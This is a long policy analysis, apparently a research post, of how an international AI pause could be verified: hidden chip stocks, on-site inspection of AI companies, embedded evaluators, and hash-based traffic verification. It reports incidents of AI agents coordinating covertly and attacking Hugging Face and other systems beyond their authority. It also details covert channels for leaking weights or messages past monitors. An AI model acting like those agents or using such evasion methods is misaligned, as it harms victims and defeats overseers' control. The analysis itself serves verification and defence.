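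Their comparison of eight proposals shows that researchers have treated the three problems unevenly. Seven of the eight include inspectors at known sites. Six include satellites, but two have no method for finding hidden sites. Only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips, which is surprising given how much of it there seems to be.

Satellite imagery becomes unreliable for finding data centres below around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building might cover only 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on such a small building is unusual, since only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. However, 3 per cent of a million buildings is still 30,000, so an analyst would need other evidence to narrow them down.

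The evidence that detection fails below 10 megawatts comes from one open-source experiment, in which a classifier correctly identified every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

For each size of site, the table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description and the number of operations the site's chips could perform in a year, assuming each H100-equivalent runs at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

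| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | FLOP in a year | What an outside observer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Very large cooling and power equipment; difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
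| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Little; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |

A cheat willing to spend a year on one run at a single site would need about 79,000 H100-equivalents for 10²⁷ FLOP, 790 for 10²⁵ and 79 for 10²⁴. Satellites have a good chance of finding 79,000 unless somebody has gone to great lengths to hide them, but satellite searches are not much use below roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Two of the eight proposals set their ban at 10²⁷, well above that. MIRI's is at 10²⁴, and a proposal for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues is at 10²⁵, so both would have to rely on tracking chips and on information from people who know about the cheating.

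Electricity records have much the same limits. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325, and these are probably undercounts. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of businesses with similar bills. Utilities would also have to cooperate, which is unlikely if their own government is hiding the site.

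Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the suspect building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to help much because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre.

Informants, whistleblowers and interviews can still lead a verifier to a site with no unusual features, but smaller sites are harder to find this way because they employ fewer people and leave less paperwork. A state can also conceal a site by disguising it, hiding it from view or keeping its power use out of records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. They think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but not impossible.

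Spreading the chips over many small sites hides them from satellites but requires more people to keep the secret. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year, independent of the others, a project with 300,000 H100-equivalents in 30 sites of 10,000 would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one being exposed that year. With 300 sites of 1,000, the chance would be 95 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and a disciplined state might do better, but a stock that large would be hard to hide for a decade.

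### The missing 1.5 per cent

Plan A's 98.5 per cent figure relies on the size of most data centres and on customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres whose owners could declare them.

The 98.5 per cent figure is a forecast of how much a competent search would find. The AI Futures Project estimated how much compute a skilful Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the agreement and had to avoid giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its 80 per cent range was 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. The missing 1.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of that range, and the authors think the hidden stock could well be much smaller. But they had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still regard the estimate as very uncertain.

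To see what a hidden stock could do, take 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent use:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.

Just 0.5 per cent of a stock of 20.2 million chips would deliver roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. These chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, and the more permissive proposals' limit of 10²⁷ in a little under ten months.

The full 1.5 per cent of that stock is about 303,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. The stock has grown since the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it reached about 46 million by the end of September 2026, and 1.5 per cent of that would be about 690,000, enough for 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

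Some of the missing chips would be broken, some would be in university basements, and some would belong to companies that had kept poor records. Plan A's worst-case assumption, that a government has them all in one secret project, is still sensible because a verifier that can't find the chips can't rule it out.

The plan can tolerate that risk because the monitored world would have far more compute than a secret project. In the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has around 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the compute used for AI research elsewhere. This gap is a large part of the argument that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

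However, 1.5 per cent of 200 million is 3 million chips, six times as many as the secret project has in that branch. The estimate of a decade may not hold with six times the compute. It also depends on how much the secret project could learn from research done elsewhere. The plan is meant to limit this by getting most progress from more compute rather than better algorithms.

### New chips and the cost of waiting

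New chips are easier to deal with because the verifier can follow them from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each one through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation at a monitored site. Transfers to anywhere else would be refused by default, and any factory the verifier couldn't track would have to stop production. They believe this would work today because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. If tracking failed, the parties could halt all production, because there are so few factories.

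Astral Codex Ten is even more confident. It calls control of the chip supply easy because the US and China have leverage over all the companies that matter and export controls already do something similar. Huawei's two million dies are a reason for caution, because they came from the most important chip factory in the world while those controls were in force. Auditors inside the factory would help, but they would also need to find out who was behind each order and track the chips to their destination. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the US and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at its own companies.

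Tracking can't recover the history of chips sold before it began. If the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips at the end of that year are new. If the parties spend the year negotiating without tracking production, somebody will later have to find all of those chips too. For example, a search that found 98.5 per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would miss about 303,000. A year later, with a stock of 60.6 million, a search with the same success rate would miss about 909,000. To miss only 303,000, it would have to find 99.5 per cent.

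A long negotiation also gives the parties time to prepare. American plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP. A government that expected a treaty could stockpile finished chips in the same way.

There is therefore a strong case for starting to track chip production before the rest of an agreement is in place. Without first settling what a pause would forbid, the United States could require chip designers and their customers to record where every new chip goes. China would still have to decide whether to trust those records, but there would be far fewer unknown chips to search for later.

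## Could inspectors verify a pause with the tools that exist now?

Once a verifier knows where the chips are, it still has to find out what they are computing. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argue that governments could do this without new technology, by sending inspectors. They call their proposal whole-lab inspection and think only political will is missing.

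### Opening the whole company

The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware. They could also read company messages, work logs, code and records of how the chips were being used. They would see roughly what a company's head of information security can see, but they could not change or stop anything.

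Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of experiments and of the jobs that staff submit to the chips. Giving inspectors access could be almost as simple as setting up accounts for them. Nobody could read all the records, so the inspectors would have AI agents search them and flag anything suspicious.

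A limit on large training runs would probably be the easiest rule to check. These runs use thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each one is for. They could search the same jobs for automated AI research. Choussat and Khoja propose that inspectors also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and make sure no AI system can start a training run by itself.

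An agreement might also restrict post-training, the training a model gets after it first learns from vast amounts of data. Inspectors would test the model before and after post-training, and check the training data to see which skills it was meant to teach or improve. Governments could then allow some kinds of post-training, such as for medical research, and forbid others. Counting chips isn't enough to enforce rules this precise. IFP warned that without better verification technology, pacing could amount to a pause. Whole-lab inspection would remove much of that worry if it worked.

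Scher and Thiergart were also fairly optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of research, but argued that access to data centres could often make up for the missing technology. They thought countries with enough political will could probably verify many agreements, even if they had to do so very soon.

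### Counting chips and switching them off

Physical inspections could begin before anyone had agreed on access to code or messages, because counting chips and installing cameras don't require that access. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could split a large training run among data centres with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would need to visit smaller sites as well as the biggest ones.

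Inspectors would also need the authority to demand a list they could check their count against. Nuclear facilities have to give the IAEA an itemised list of their nuclear material. Krawec considers an equivalent for data centres, covering everything from chips and memory to cooling systems, and rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to require it. That obstacle is political rather than technical, since a treaty could create the power.

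The simplest rule to check is that the chips are switched off. Inspectors would disconnect the servers, put tamper-evident seals on them and leave cameras running, much as nuclear inspectors do with stored material. A company can't disguise what a chip is doing if the chip has no power, and inspectors learn nothing about the company's models by looking at it. Before sealing the servers, inspectors would have to test a random sample in case some contained scrap instead of working chips.

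A government could break the seals, but the cameras would show it. If it restarted 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent use, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29 days, giving the other side several weeks to respond. Under MIRI's much lower limit, the other side would have only hours.

Sealing chips also stops companies from using them to serve customers. Most proposals for a pause would let companies keep running existing models, which takes many chips, and inspectors would need another way to check those chips. Sealing therefore seems better suited to a short emergency halt, or to chips that nobody needs for permitted work, than to a pause lasting years.

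Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise that keeps chips available for inference but makes them bad at training. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's questions and answers, but not the updates to the model's weights that the groups would have to keep exchanging in a large training run. They think inspectors would need physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to code.

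### Can inspectors rely on company records?

In an ordinary data centre, inspectors can see racks, cables and cooling equipment, which look the same whether a training run is permitted or forbidden. They could measure power use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would reliably distinguish one kind of work from another if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what known workloads look like. But they would still depend mostly on the company's records, and would need to know whether those records were complete and whether anyone could spot a violation in them in time.

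OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack to trace it, even though its staff had more access to the company's systems than an inspector with read-only permissions would have.

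Other cases took longer to become public. OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that companies admitted after the Hugging Face attack. This timing doesn't show when OpenAI found out. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

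OpenAI's systems had kept enough records for investigators to reconstruct much of what happened. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI's monitoring hadn't raised the alarm soon enough.

A nine-day delay would matter less for a large training run than it did for a cyberattack. In nine days, the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 30 times MIRI's limit but less than a third of 10²⁶. Somebody must also reserve many chips for a large run, which is hard to overlook.

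However, OpenAI's managers hadn't planned the attack or tried to keep it out of the logs. A government that ordered a forbidden run would plan it and try to hide it. It could label the run as permitted work, or switch off logging for part of a data centre. Inspectors might notice a hall full of chips drawing power with no recorded jobs, but a false label would be much harder to detect.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also shows how much material inspectors would face. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If each of them had read one message or file a minute for eight hours a day, together they would have got through about 8,600 of the 70,000. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered significantly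 less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Whole-lab inspection would depend on the same kind of help. Permanent inspectors would have months to learn a company's systems, and AI agents may become better at this work. But METR reported in October that two researchers had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses. Those weaknesses would also have affected inspectors who relied on that monitoring.

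I'd therefore trust inspectors much more to enforce a limit on large training runs than to enforce one on AI-led research. They can find a large run by checking the few jobs that use the most compute. Evidence of AI-led research may be spread across thousands of small experiments, and inspectors would need to judge how much of the thinking behind each one came from a person.

### What would each side learn about the other?

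Choussat and Khoja accept that inspections would make AI companies transparent to a competing nation. They consider this tolerable because the companies' secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems. Even if companies closed those gaps, a foreign government could bribe or coerce staff, hack the networks or hide spyware in hardware. Choussat and Khoja expect a country that raced ahead to lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

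AI companies are probably poorly protected against spying by states, but inspectors would still learn more than spies. An inspector could search the whole code repository and ask an engineer to explain it, while a spy gets only what can be stolen and may not know what is missing.

In August 2026, an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, made the opposing case. Its central example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. To check the declarations, that body might want to know how many chips each country has, how they are connected and what they are running. From this, it could work out how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

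The argument builds on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that shows a state is complying may also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found this problem much worse for biological weapons than for missiles in silos. A missile silo has one obvious purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a factory full of commercial secrets. AI data centres are as large and fixed as silos, but a single cluster, like a fermenter, may have several uses, including permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

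Giving the verifier less information helps protect the secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance. Even limited reports can be revealing. A series of reports on chip use, for example, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them until it had better AI to analyse them. Better analysis would also help catch violations. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would expose more secrets. War on the Rocks describes this risk when it warns that fixing one problem can make another worse.

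Whole-lab inspection could also spread methods that make hidden chips more productive. Suppose Chinese inspectors learned an American method that trained the same model with a third of the compute. Any 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden in China could then do the work of 300,000. Inspections would have made cheating more rewarding at undeclared sites, even while making it harder at known laboratories. How much this matters depends on whether Chinese spies would have obtained the method anyway, and Choussat and Khoja's argument is most useful on that question.

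The argument in War on the Rocks describes drawbacks that a government would weigh against the danger of having no agreement, so it doesn't rule out a compromise between the two sides. Choussat and Khoja reply that this danger could grow large enough to outweigh the drawbacks. Rogue AI agents, mass unemployment and terrorists with new weapons would threaten both countries wherever the AI came from, so each would have a reason to let the other check its compliance. They point out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades visiting each other's bases and counting nuclear warheads.

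Those visits show that rivals will accept inspectors at very sensitive sites. But an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, whereas access to an AI company's code would reveal much about how to build its models.

The talks that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty are less encouraging. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Although the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war months before, they couldn't agree on inspections and settled for the partial ban.

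According to War on the Rocks, a deal also depends on how the leading country sees its advantage in AI. If it believes the advantage will last and prove decisive, it has little reason to give its rival any warning of what it is doing. Shared danger might persuade two countries to make a deal if they expect to stay level, but it may not persuade a country that expects to win.

Choussat and Khoja think that if either country refused inspections, the other could still slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These measures might work as a threat, but they wouldn't verify a pause. A government that had just suffered sabotage or a cyberattack would also be even less willing to let the attacker's inspectors in.

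### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

American AI companies have started to give outside evaluators access, which gives some indication of how much they will accept. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 12 September, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month that called for external auditors or evaluators.

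Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's position is more independent. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools, and employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require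 METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

Anthropic withholds some information even from METR, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies, but it will consider sharing it when an assessment really requires it.

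OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models try to undermine the company's control over them. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it stresses that it may publicly explain the limits of its access.
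- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

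This is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

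Employees may also be afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believe it was over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. An engineer who spoke frankly to a rival government's inspectors could face much worse than dismissal.

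| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four pilots | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the inspectors | A nonprofit that Anthropic invited | Organisations that OpenAI chose | A rival government |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, with a few exclusions such as model architecture | Selected material for an agreed task | Messages, work logs, code, chip records and hardware |
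| Whom they can question | Employees, much as a colleague would | Approved employees, in some of the pilots | Employees at the company and its data centres |
| Who gets the results | The public, with narrow redactions | OpenAI and the public, with limits that vary by pilot | The rival government |

These arrangements fall far short of what a rival state would need to verify a pause. The evaluators assess risks and safety practices, but they don't have to account for every chip or rule out a secret training run, and they come from organisations that the companies chose. If Anthropic won't routinely show its model architecture to a friendly American nonprofit, it would presumably object far more strongly to showing its code to Chinese inspectors, and the US government might object too.

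The evaluators could still help test whether whole-lab inspection works. For example, Anthropic could have a few employees hide a permitted training run from the METR team and see how long the team took to find it.

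## How could a data centre's workloads be checked without exposing its secrets?

Inspectors who can read a company's code and messages learn much more than whether it is keeping to a pause. Some researchers therefore want equipment that would let a rival government check a data centre's work without seeing it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya published by MIRI in June 2026, describes how this could work in existing data centres. It assumes that the prover's government and companies are conspiring to cheat, that the verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets, and that both sides have some of the best hackers in the world.

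The verifier's devices would record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, while the prover kept the data. Later, the verifier would pick some fingerprints at random. The prover would load the matching data into computers in a sealed room at its own data centre, and those computers would repeat the work and check whether the result matched the one recorded. The verifier would learn only whether the record was true and whether the work was allowed.

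Shavit proposed a similar design in 2023. The prover would give the verifier fingerprints of its training records, and the two would repeat parts of the training on a "trusted cluster" cut off from outside networks. Both sides would have to trust that cluster's chips. Cankaya's design doesn't require shared trusted chips, which is its main advantage if the two sides are the United States and China.

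### Recording the traffic

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, or find other data that gives the same hash. Handing over a hash therefore commits the prover to one version of the data without revealing it, and cryptographers call this a commitment.

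Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot.

1. The question reaches the servers through a cable fitted with a network tap, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both as part of a stream that also contains file transfers, engineers' commands and other customers' messages.
2. The tap hashes the stream in chunks without interpreting it.
3. The hashes go to the verifier, and the prover receives an identical copy.
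4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sent nothing else.
5. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each group of hashes is supposed to represent, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.

The tap has fixed circuits and no software, so there is very little to hack.

A tap that only copied traffic would leave the prover several ways to send hidden messages. Data crosses a network in packets, and each packet has a header with addresses and other technical details. The sender can choose some of these details freely. For example, a computer opening a connection might use port number 5000 to signal a zero and 5001 to signal a one. At 1,000 connections a second, that would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The prover could also send messages by varying the gaps between packets.

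To prevent this, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway that replaces the arbitrary details with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

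A verifier can work out a very short message from its hash. If each hash covered one token (a word or part of a word), the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could identify any sequence of up to about four tokens within a month, or about seven if it tried only likely combinations. They suggest putting at least ten tokens under each hash, or hashing many packets together.

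That precaution would leave a rival with no text or code to analyse, even if it stored the hashes until it had better AI, a concern raised in War on the Rocks. But the number of hashes might still show how busy the data centre had been.

### Checking a sample

The verifier can challenge any stored hash, even months later. It sends the challenge into the sealed room through a cable that carries light in only one direction. The prover supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the work. The computers in the room hash the data to confirm that it is what the tap recorded. They then repeat the computation and check whether the agreement allowed it.

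Repeating the computation has to give exactly the same answer, because a prover could hide information in any differences that the verifier tolerated. This is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the model was divided among the chips, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that, under certain conditions, this kind of record makes the output of two common inference programs repeatable without slowing them down.

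A prover that can't produce data matching its hash fails the check. If the data matches but repeating the computation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or a technical fault may have occurred. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating such cases to negotiators. They would need to agree on it before the system started operating, because otherwise a prover could cheat and blame every mismatch on faulty equipment.

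Once the work has been repeated, the computers can automatically compare a model's weights with a list of approved models. Deciding whether somebody used an approved model for a forbidden purpose is harder because it takes judgement, and Cankaya suggests giving some of those decisions to AI inspectors inside the room. Because the prover has to keep the data, the verifier could check it again when better software became available, so a cheat would have to get past the newer software too.

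### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

A chip supplied by the verifier might secretly send the prover's data to the verifier, and one supplied by the prover might produce false results. Inspecting the chips wouldn't rule out tampering, because researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the traces of other elements added to the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

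In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own chips and uses them to check the other's. The parts both sides must trust are much simpler. The most important is an optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that light from one cable continues into two. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

The tap belongs to the verifier, so the prover needs to know exactly what it sends out. A splitter on the outgoing cable gives the prover a copy, which it compares with its own calculation of the expected hashes to detect any other data. But the tap might also hide a message in the timing of the signal or the properties of the light. The prover therefore passes the hashes through its own device, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back and changes the timing. Another splitter gives the verifier a copy of the device's output, so it can check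 that the device hasn't altered any hashes.

The sealed room works in a similar way. It contains at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. To get a false clean result, the prover would have to hack the verifier's computer. To steal data through that computer, the verifier would have to get it past the comparison with the others. The verifier could still leak data one bit at a time by making its computer disagree on purpose, so the two sides would need to limit unexplained disagreements.

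Repeating the work of a large AI model takes powerful chips, which are too complicated to make fully secure. Each side would therefore use a small, simple computer to manage an ordinary AI chip. The small computer would give the AI chip the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed answer. Even a sabotaged AI chip then couldn't fake a match, because it wouldn't have the answer it needed to match.

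### How many samples are enough?

The verifier can check only a small part of the traffic, and the odds work as they do when inspectors examine chips at random. If a fraction *f* of the records would fail a check and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,000 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95 per cent. Cankaya gives the chance for several sample sizes.

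| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The number of samples needed hardly depends on the data centre's size. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 samples would be roughly one request in 5.7 million. That is why the computers in the sealed room might fit in as few as three server racks.

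Missing even 0.1 per cent of the work could still matter under a strict agreement. In a data centre with 200,000 H100s, that is equivalent to 200 chips working full time on something forbidden. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 145 days. But the verifier would take new samples every day, so cheating on this scale would have a 5 per cent chance of going undetected for one day and a 0.25 per cent chance for two. After 30 days, the verifier would have checked 90,000 records, enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching forbidden work that made up only 0.0033 per cent of the total, or about seven chips' worth.

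The formula assumes that checking a record of a violation always reveals it. It also counts records rather than computation. A forbidden training run might use thousands of chips for weeks and leave only a few records among billions, so the verifier would have to sample the most demanding jobs more heavily. Baker and colleagues point out that the prover could also exaggerate how much computing a permitted job needed and use the difference for something else. To catch that, the verifier would have to check how long the job really takes and whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done.

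### What if the record is incomplete?

Sampling can't find work that left no record, so the design depends on the taps covering every route into and out of the monitored chips. The design also can't check data centres the verifier doesn't know about.

An extra cable is the most obvious way to bypass the taps, but radio signals, sound and power lines can also carry data. Cankaya proposes monitoring the building with guards, cameras and sensors, and blocking hidden signals with filters and jammers. The aim is to get any remaining leak below a few thousand bits a second, which is much more achievable than stopping leaks completely.

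Limiting how fast data can leave a monitored site would make it very hard to train a secret model there and use it elsewhere. At 1,000 bits a second, a model whose weights fill one terabyte would take about 250 years to transfer. But the limit would do little to stop secret research whose result fits on a few pages, since a ten-kilobyte description of a better training method would take only 80 seconds to send.

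A prover could even send information by faking hardware failures, choosing the word at which each one interrupts an answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would normally have about 96 failures a day, so faking them at that rate could carry roughly 1,000 bits a day.

A project could do a lot of secret work inside the data centre and send out only a very short result. Taps at the data centre's edge wouldn't stop the chips from doing that work, so the verifier would need other evidence of how busy the chips had been. It could tap the cables inside the data centre, or fill the chips' spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back, which would show that the memory wasn't holding something else. Measuring electricity use is less helpful than it might appear. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a verifier could measure how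 much energy the declared work should take, but the party being checked could still choose the type of arithmetic and data for any hidden work, and a power meter can't reveal that choice.

### Why is inference easier to check than training?

A chatbot's answer depends on the model's weights, the question and a few settings. The weights stay the same during inference, so once the computers in the sealed room have a copy of the model, they need very little new data to reproduce an answer. Even a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes. The computers can also check each answer separately.

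Training changes the weights at every step. To repeat a step from the middle of a run, the verifier's computer would need the weights from just before that step, the other values that the training method carries over between steps, and the data used in the step. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, and a long run produces many versions of them.

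The heavy traffic between chips during training also makes the taps harder to place. For inference, a verifier could put them around groups of a few hundred chips, where they would mainly capture questions, answers and files. For a large training run, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the very fast connections inside it. Tapping only the connections between groups could miss an entire frontier training run if the groups are large enough. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that a group of Google's AI chips can contain more than 9,000 of them, so such a run could take place inside a single group.

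*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes distinguishing inference from frontier training by testing whether the work is compartmentalised, meaning that it divides into many small pieces that each need little data and computing. The paper argues that inference is naturally compartmentalised and that frontier training can't be. It also describes ways to verify compartmentalisation without revealing confidential information.

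This would suit a pause that let companies keep running their existing models. If the verifier could show that the work was too fragmented to be frontier training, it wouldn't have to understand each program or judge its purpose. Any training the agreement allowed would need separate checks.

The test wouldn't stop inference from helping a training project elsewhere. Companies often train models on text written by other models. A government could have an approved model write such text at a monitored site, then use it to train a new model on hidden chips. The monitored site would pass the test because it had done only inference.

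### Limiting unexplained output

A model's ordinary answers could also carry hidden messages. A chatbot usually picks each token at random from several plausible ones, and a cheat could control those picks to encode a message in text that looks normal.

If nobody checks the choices, a token from a vocabulary of about 152,000 can carry up to 17 bits. Repeating the computation with the same random numbers removes most of this freedom. Cankaya and colleagues use an earlier estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain because of small differences in rounding. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be

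200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak out of the data centre in under three days. This assumes the worst case, where every chip is busy and the cheat controls all the output, but it is a much larger leak than the others. Reproducing the answers exactly would prevent most of this leak.

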